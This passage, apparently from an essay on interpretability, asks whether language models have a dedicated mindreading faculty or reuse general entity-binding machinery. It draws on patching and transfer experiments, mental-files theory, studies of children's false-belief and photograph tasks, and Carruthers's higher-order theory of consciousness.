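Steele and colleagues disagree with part of this, arguing that the mark for a context, such as a belief or a painting, is not just another entity label. A direction that separates "in the movie" from "in reality" worked across properties as different as hair, wealth and material, so it doesn't seem to encode any particular attribute. They also point out that models usually get worse at binding as the number of entities grows, whereas Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy stayed between 0.85 and 0.95 as the number of contexts rose from one to four. But four contexts are too few to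 show a difference, since a Qwen2.5 model of the same size could hold at least 24 ordinary pairs in Ravulapalli and Chadha's tests. The two kinds of mark may therefore work the same way, even though they identify different things.

A shared format doesn't show that the components are shared. Li and Webb's small networks learned binding IDs even without attention heads, so training may tend to produce this format whenever a task requires binding. If so, a single model could have two separate sets of components that use it, one for beliefs and one for everything else.

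To show that a model uses the same components for agents and things, researchers have to compare the two inside one model. The transfer from coloured shapes to people does this in LLaMA-13B, but it tests where people live, which isn't a mental state. The subspaces that Steele and colleagues trained on hypotheticals also changed answers about beliefs in the same small models. When Tsvilodub and colleagues disabled units that respond to mental-state stories, performance on the boxes task fell too, though general damage to the model could explain some of the drop.

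Steele and colleagues also trained a subspace in Qwen2.5-14B on beliefs that the model had to infer from what a character saw, then applied it to paintings whose colours the model also had to infer. The subspace controlled those colours almost completely, with a transfer of 0.996. Subspaces trained on stated values transferred less well, and about equally to stated and inferred values (0.77 and 0.75). The model may therefore store an inferred value in a similar way whether or not the inference involves a mind. However, this result comes from one model, and if the swap happens at the colour word, it may do little more than change the colour word itself.

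There is hardly any evidence about whether models learn to track objects before agents. Llama-7B still used its box-tracking circuit after training on arithmetic, so later training can reuse an older circuit, but that experiment didn't involve agents. Much of the text that models learn from is about people, so there is no obvious reason to expect them to learn to track objects first. Researchers could use the public training checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo to find out when a model begins to track boxes, when it begins to track what characters know, and whether the second ability uses the same heads as the first.

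The most ambitious claim is that tracking agents requires nothing beyond the general machinery for binding entities. The stories about who can see whom count against it, because before instruction tuning Qwen2.5-14B could bind Bob and Carla to their drinks but mostly failed when visibility mattered. Still, the model may have had the general machinery and failed to apply it to a harder text.

### What a transfer has to show

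Suppose researchers run the experiment with two machines whose logs replace Bob's and Carla's beliefs, then patch the pointer from the machine story into the story about people. Which result would show that the model uses the same component for both stories?

A preprint from June 2026 helps to answer this. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four kinds of evidence about an attention head:

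1. Disabling the head damages the behaviour.
2. A probe can read the relevant information from the head's activation.
3. Putting the head's original activation back, in the same prompt, repairs the damage.
4. Moving the activation into a different prompt carries the proposed computation with it.

Researchers often stop at the third step. Quirke shows that heads can pass the first three tests and fail the fourth.

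The clearest example involves adding and subtracting clock times in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Disabling five heads lowered the log probability of the right answers by 1.875, and by at most 0.486 on other kinds of prompt. For the leading head, restoring its activation on the words of the prompt reversed 82% of the damage. But patching that activation into another prompt carried over a good deal of general context and nothing that specifically meant "add". When Quirke moved it from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt, the log probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, compared with 1.338 in a control where both prompts involved the same operation.

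None of the heads that Quirke tested this way transferred a computation cleanly. The full test covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of three models and five kinds of task.

Quirke is careful not to treat a failed transfer as proof that there was nothing to transfer. When the target prompt left the task open, transferring a vector known to represent a task raised success from 0.267 to 0.800. The same vector had no effect when the prompt contained an explicit instruction to do something else. In a tiny transformer trained on addition and subtraction, the method could override such an instruction, but only one of three training runs had produced a compact state to transfer.

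The experiment with the machines would therefore need several controls. The patch should change the model's answer to the drink in the corresponding place, not only raise that drink's score. A patch from a machine story whose answer is in the *same* place as Bob's should not change the answer about Bob. Researchers would also need to measure how well a pointer transfers between two differently worded stories about people, because a weak transfer from machines to people would be impossible to interpret without this baseline.

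By this standard, the ablations by Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that mindreading and the boxes task need some of the same units, but not that those units do the same thing in both tasks.

### The argument against a dedicated faculty

The case against a mindreading faculty in language models goes roughly like this:

1. A dedicated mindreading faculty would have to be distinct from the systems that track things in general.
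2. Language models answer questions about beliefs by binding values to characters, objects and contexts, and then retrieving them.
3. The machinery that does this also tracks things without minds.
4. Answering questions about beliefs takes nothing else.
5. So language models have no dedicated mindreading faculty.

The first premise comes from the definition of such a faculty and is fairly demanding. The second has good support for short, formulaic stories in a handful of models, the newest from 2024. Nobody has checked it in the much stronger models of 2026, whose weights are mostly not public.

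The third premise is true if it means that the format is the same. But two separate systems could share a format, so the argument also requires shared components, and there is still little evidence for them.

The fourth premise is the weakest. The visibility mechanism is the least understood part of the lookback account, and nobody has tested whether it also handles linked logs. The router for beliefs shares a component with the routers for hypotheticals and the past, but it might also have its own component.

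No experiment so far has produced a result that only a dedicated faculty for tracking agents could explain. The closest candidate is the single "belief head" in Pythia-1B, but it may just be copying from the text.

### A faculty built from general parts

One could accept the argument about shared parts and still hold that there is a faculty for tracking agents. If a faculty is defined by its function, its parts can be ordinary, just as a corkscrew is a device for opening bottles even if it consists only of levers and a screw.

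*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) develops a detailed version of this idea for human minds. It proposes that a theory of mind is like a domain-specific programming language, a small language designed for one kind of problem. SQL, for example, is a language for searching databases. It has efficient methods for sorting and filtering, but a programmer who wants to find an apartment near a train station has to supply the facts about apartments and stations.

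Their example for mindreading is memo, a language whose basic statements include "knows", "wants", "thinks" and "chooses". The compiler, the program that runs memo code, contains general rules for how agents update their beliefs and choose their actions, but nothing about walls, food trucks or plane tickets.

This is a reply to an old objection by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. He argued that a specialised system should have access to only limited information, but almost any fact could be relevant to what someone believes, so it is hard to see how a system could specialise in beliefs. Chandra and colleagues follow Peter Carruthers, who suggested in 2006 that a mindreading faculty could get information from other systems. It could then use any small part of what the mind knows, as long as it doesn't have to search through all of it.

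They built a demonstration with the language model DeepSeek V4. In one problem, Travis lives in San Diego and buys a plane ticket to visit Rachel, who studies somewhere in the University of California system. The model had to judge whether he thinks she is at Irvine. It listed the campuses, estimated how attractive it would be to drive or fly to each, and wrote a program in memo. The result was that he probably doesn't, since Irvine is an easy drive from San Diego. When the question was only which of two drives is faster, the model wrote ordinary Python code instead of using memo.

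The demonstration shows that a system can be specialised for minds and still depend on general machinery for nearly all its information. Even the specialised part can be built from general-purpose parts, as domain-specific languages often consist of functions written in a general-purpose language such as Python. The specialised system here is outside the network, so the demonstration isn't evidence that DeepSeek V4 contains one. But if a transformer had something similar, its mindreading system could use the same binding IDs, lookbacks and value slots as everything else.

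This risks counting too many abilities as faculties. A model that answers questions about brochures must also combine its general parts in a suitable way, but nobody would want to credit it with a brochure faculty. To count as a faculty, the combination should be stable, the model should use it across many different stories about minds, and it should be possible to damage it without damaging the model's record of things. Memo's compiler passes this test, because every memo program uses it and ordinary Python code runs without it, but no one has found a part of a language model that passes.

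### What binding leaves out

The other reply is to dispute the fourth premise directly, on the grounds that mindreading involves things binding doesn't, such as inferring a belief from what someone saw, attributing desires, and predicting actions. The mechanistic experiments have hardly tested the last two. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* states that its texts don't test whether a model can predict what someone will do.

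Even the tests of belief are less demanding than they look. In memo, "knows" gives an agent access to a fact that the program already holds, like a pointer to an entry in a shared list. "Thinks" is more complicated because it builds a separate model of the world for that agent, which may differ from the real world. Chandra and colleagues removed "thinks" from memo and found that the reduced version makes the same mistake as many three-year-olds. When a sweet box contains a pencil, it predicts that a friend who hasn't looked inside will expect a pencil.

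Nobody in the stories about Bob and Carla believes anything false, so a model could list which containers each character knows about and answer "unknown" for the rest. The evidence for lookbacks is therefore mostly about tracking knowledge rather than belief. The example of Anna's cup does involve a false belief, but the text usually states it, so the model doesn't have to infer it.

Desires are easier to represent in this framework. A child can understand that an adult wants broccoli, even if the child prefers crackers, before understanding that the adult could be mistaken. A binding mechanism can also store a desire easily, since the grid for people already has places for what Brad loves and dislikes. Binding doesn't explain how a model would infer a desire from someone's behaviour, or use it to predict what they will do next.

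A simple inference shows how much more is involved. Chandra and colleagues model an experiment in which infants watch an agent jump towards a goal, while a screen hides whatever lies underneath the jump. Adults infer that there is probably a wall. The model assumes that the agent knows whether there is a wall, and chooses each action with a probability that depends on its utility U, which is the reward minus the cost:

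P(action) ∝ exp(β · U)

A larger β means that the agent chooses the better action more reliably. Suppose that β is 5, that reaching the goal is worth 1, and that walking costs 0.2 and jumping 0.6 (these numbers are made up):

| | U(walk) | U(jump) | Probability of jumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wall | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Wall | 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 0.95 |

If the probability of a wall was 0.5 before the jump, then after the jump it is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.12), or about 0.89.

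Binding could keep track of the agent, the goal and the effort each action takes, but it couldn't compare the actions or infer from the jump that there was a wall. A language model that gets such questions right must do something more, whether it compares the actions explicitly or relies on a large stock of patterns learned from text.

This makes it very likely that tracking agents requires more than binding. It doesn't show that models have a dedicated *mindreading* faculty, because the extra steps might be general too. For example, a model could use the same comparison of costs and rewards to advise a reader on which route to take.

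### Photographs, signs and notes

Psychologists have spent decades on the same question about people, mainly by replacing the mind in a false-belief story with an object. In Zaitchik's photograph task from 1990, someone photographs a person lying on a mat. While the photograph develops, a different person lies down on the mat, and the experimenter asks the child who will be on the mat in the picture. If children found false beliefs hard only because beliefs are mental, the photograph task should have been easy for them.

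Zaitchik's children did worse on the photograph task than on the false-belief task. Perner, Leekam and colleagues report in an unpublished manuscript, *Misrepresentation and Referential Confusion*, that 41% of the three-year-olds passed the false-belief task and 31% passed the photograph task. Among four-year-olds, the figures were 84% and 61%. This looked like evidence that children have a single, general difficulty understanding representations of any kind.

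But tasks of similar difficulty don't necessarily require the same ability. Perner and colleagues gave both tasks to 66 children, and 21 passed both. If the two abilities were unrelated, we would expect 18.5 to pass both. The correlation between the tasks was only 0.15 and not statistically significant.

They also found that in a version of the picture task with drawings, very young children answered correctly 53% of the time, and 94% of the time when the experimenter pointed at the back of the drawing and made sure they looked at it. Directing attention to the person with the false belief didn't help in the same way. Perner and colleagues conclude that in the picture task children confuse whether the question is about the picture or reality, whereas in the belief task they don't understand that someone can get reality wrong. In a language model, confusing the picture with reality would be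 a failure of the router.

Children with autism tended to pass the photograph task and fail the false-belief task, which many researchers took as evidence of a specific problem with understanding mental states. Perner and Leekam (2008), in *The curious incident of the photo that was accused of being false*, object that the two tasks aren't equivalent. A photograph of someone on a mat still correctly shows the scene when it was taken, even after that person gets up, whereas Sally's belief about where the marble is now is false.

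A signpost is a better match because, like Sally, it can be wrong about the present, as when it shows the ice-cream van by the church after the van has moved to the market. Perner and Leekam report that children's performance on false signs is strongly associated with their performance on false beliefs, and that children with autism also have severe problems with a task about misleading signals. The difficulty may therefore be with anything that misrepresents the world, mental or not.

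Cohen, Sasaki and German (2015), in *Specialized mechanisms for theory of mind*, defend the opposite view. They point out that performance on two tasks can correlate without any shared mechanism, because both tasks also require memory, attention and the ability to hold back the obvious answer. Two separate abilities might also develop at the same age. They compared adults' reasoning about false beliefs and false written notes, which also describe the world incorrectly. Adults were faster and more accurate with beliefs, and two further experiments ruled out some differences in task demands as the explanation. They conclude that people have mechanisms specifically for mental states. But people have far more practice with mistaken beliefs than with mistaken notes, which could give beliefs an advantage even if one general system handles both.

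Studies of brain injuries are closer to ablation experiments. In *Testing the domain-specificity of a theory of mind deficit in brain-injured patients*, Apperly, Samson and colleagues gave 11 patients a false-belief test and a matched photograph test, and found a very similar pattern on both. But an injury could damage two separate systems at once, as could disabling units in a language model, so similar losses are weaker evidence for a shared system than a clean dissociation would be for separate ones.

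Cohen and colleagues' warning about correlations also applies to language models. Across 48 models, Tsvilodub and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between accuracy on mindreading and pragmatics. Larger models are better at both, which alone would produce a correlation. Even after controlling for model size, mindreading scores predicted pragmatics better than scores on grammar and sentence inference did. But mindreading and pragmatics might still both depend on many other abilities.

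The debate about people includes a position missing from the argument about language models, that a system could be specialised for *representations*, including beliefs, signs and maps, without being specialised for minds. The shared router that Steele and colleagues describe is closer to this than to ordinary entity binding, but it is broader because it also covers hypotheticals and the past. Their texts don't include the most useful comparison, a box with the wrong label, which would be much closer to a false belief than a cup that is green in a painting and red in reality. The painting isn't a misrepresentation, because the painter may never have meant to show the real cup.

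Changing the control stories that researchers use to find mental-state units would also help. Tsvilodub and colleagues call one set of controls "false photographs", but their example, an out-of-date printed bus schedule, works more like a false sign, because passengers rely on it for the current departure time and it is wrong. A unit that responds to any misrepresentation of the world will respond to both the false belief and the schedule, so the comparison will tend to miss it. Using real photographs and false signs as separate controls would show which units respond to minds and which respond to misrepresentation in general.

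### Files with an owner

Mental-files theory gives a more exact account of how belief attribution could grow out of the tracking of objects. On this theory, the mind keeps a file for each object it thinks about, and collects information about the object there. Perner, Huemer and Leahy extended it to beliefs in 2015. To represent what Sally thinks, a child opens a second file for the marble and indexes it to Sally:

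- Marble: in the box.
- Marble, for Sally: in the basket.

A link between the two files records that they are about the same marble. The child uses the first file to answer questions about reality and the second to predict where Sally will look.

The files are general, and people use them for marbles and boxes as well as for other people. Only the index to an agent is specific to mindreading. In language models, the index might correspond to the character's ordering ID in a lookback, or to the part of the router that selects Anna's belief. The resemblance is limited because the mind keeps its files, whereas the models mostly seem to go back to the text when someone asks a question. No one has tested whether the router can select Anna's belief when Ben has a different one, which an index to an agent would have to do.

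Mental-files theory also suggests a test that the experiments on contexts left out. Anna can believe that the baker is tall without believing that Ben is tall, even though Ben is the baker. The theory explains this with two unlinked files for Anna's beliefs, one about the baker and one about Ben. A model with only a mark for "belief" and a value slot might wrongly attribute to Anna the belief that Ben is tall. Researchers could look for this mistake in the model's answers, and then check whether the vectors at "Ben" contain Anna's information about the baker.

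### Carruthers's theory of consciousness

Whether a system has a mindreading faculty also matters for one theory of consciousness. Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious because of a thought or other representation of that state. In *Phenomenal Consciousness* (2000), Carruthers defended a dispositional version, in which the thought doesn't have to occur. An experience of red is conscious if it is in a short-term memory store whose contents are available to a mindreading system, so that the system could form the thought "I am seeing red" at any moment. He argued that this availability gives the experience a second content, so that it represents *seeming* red as well as red.

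If the only candidate for a mindreading system in a language model is the general machinery for binding and contexts, then on one reading Carruthers's condition fails. In his theory, the mindreading system matters because it can treat an experience as an experience. A system that handles "Anna believes the cup is blue" in the same way as "the cup is blue in the painting" may not represent belief as a mental state at all, and making an experience available to it wouldn't give that experience a second content. Also, if any general system could meet the condition, being available to memory or planning might be enough, and the theory would lose what distinguishes it from theories that don't require higher-order thoughts.

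On the other reading, a general system could meet the condition, as long as it lets the model distinguish how things seem from how they are. The mindreading faculty wouldn't need its own components. The experience gets its second content from how the system can use it, and a general system might be able to form the thought "this seems red to me" and reason from it correctly. Even in Carruthers's own account, the mindreading faculty doesn't have to work alone, since it can query other systems.

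The second reading seems closer to the reasoning behind the theory, which depends on what the mindreading system can do with an experience. But it requires an ability that none of the experiments on belief have shown. A model that keeps Anna's blue separate from the real red may be able to report both colours without having a concept of seeming that it could apply to its own states.

It would also have to apply that concept to itself. The experiments on Bob, Carla and Anna are about characters in a text, whereas Carruthers's condition concerns states of the system whose consciousness is in question. Even a dedicated faculty for other people's beliefs wouldn't satisfy it unless the model's own states were available to that faculty, and unless some of those states were experiences or something like them. (Carruthers himself has since given up the theory in favour of one that doesn't require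 higher-order thoughts.)
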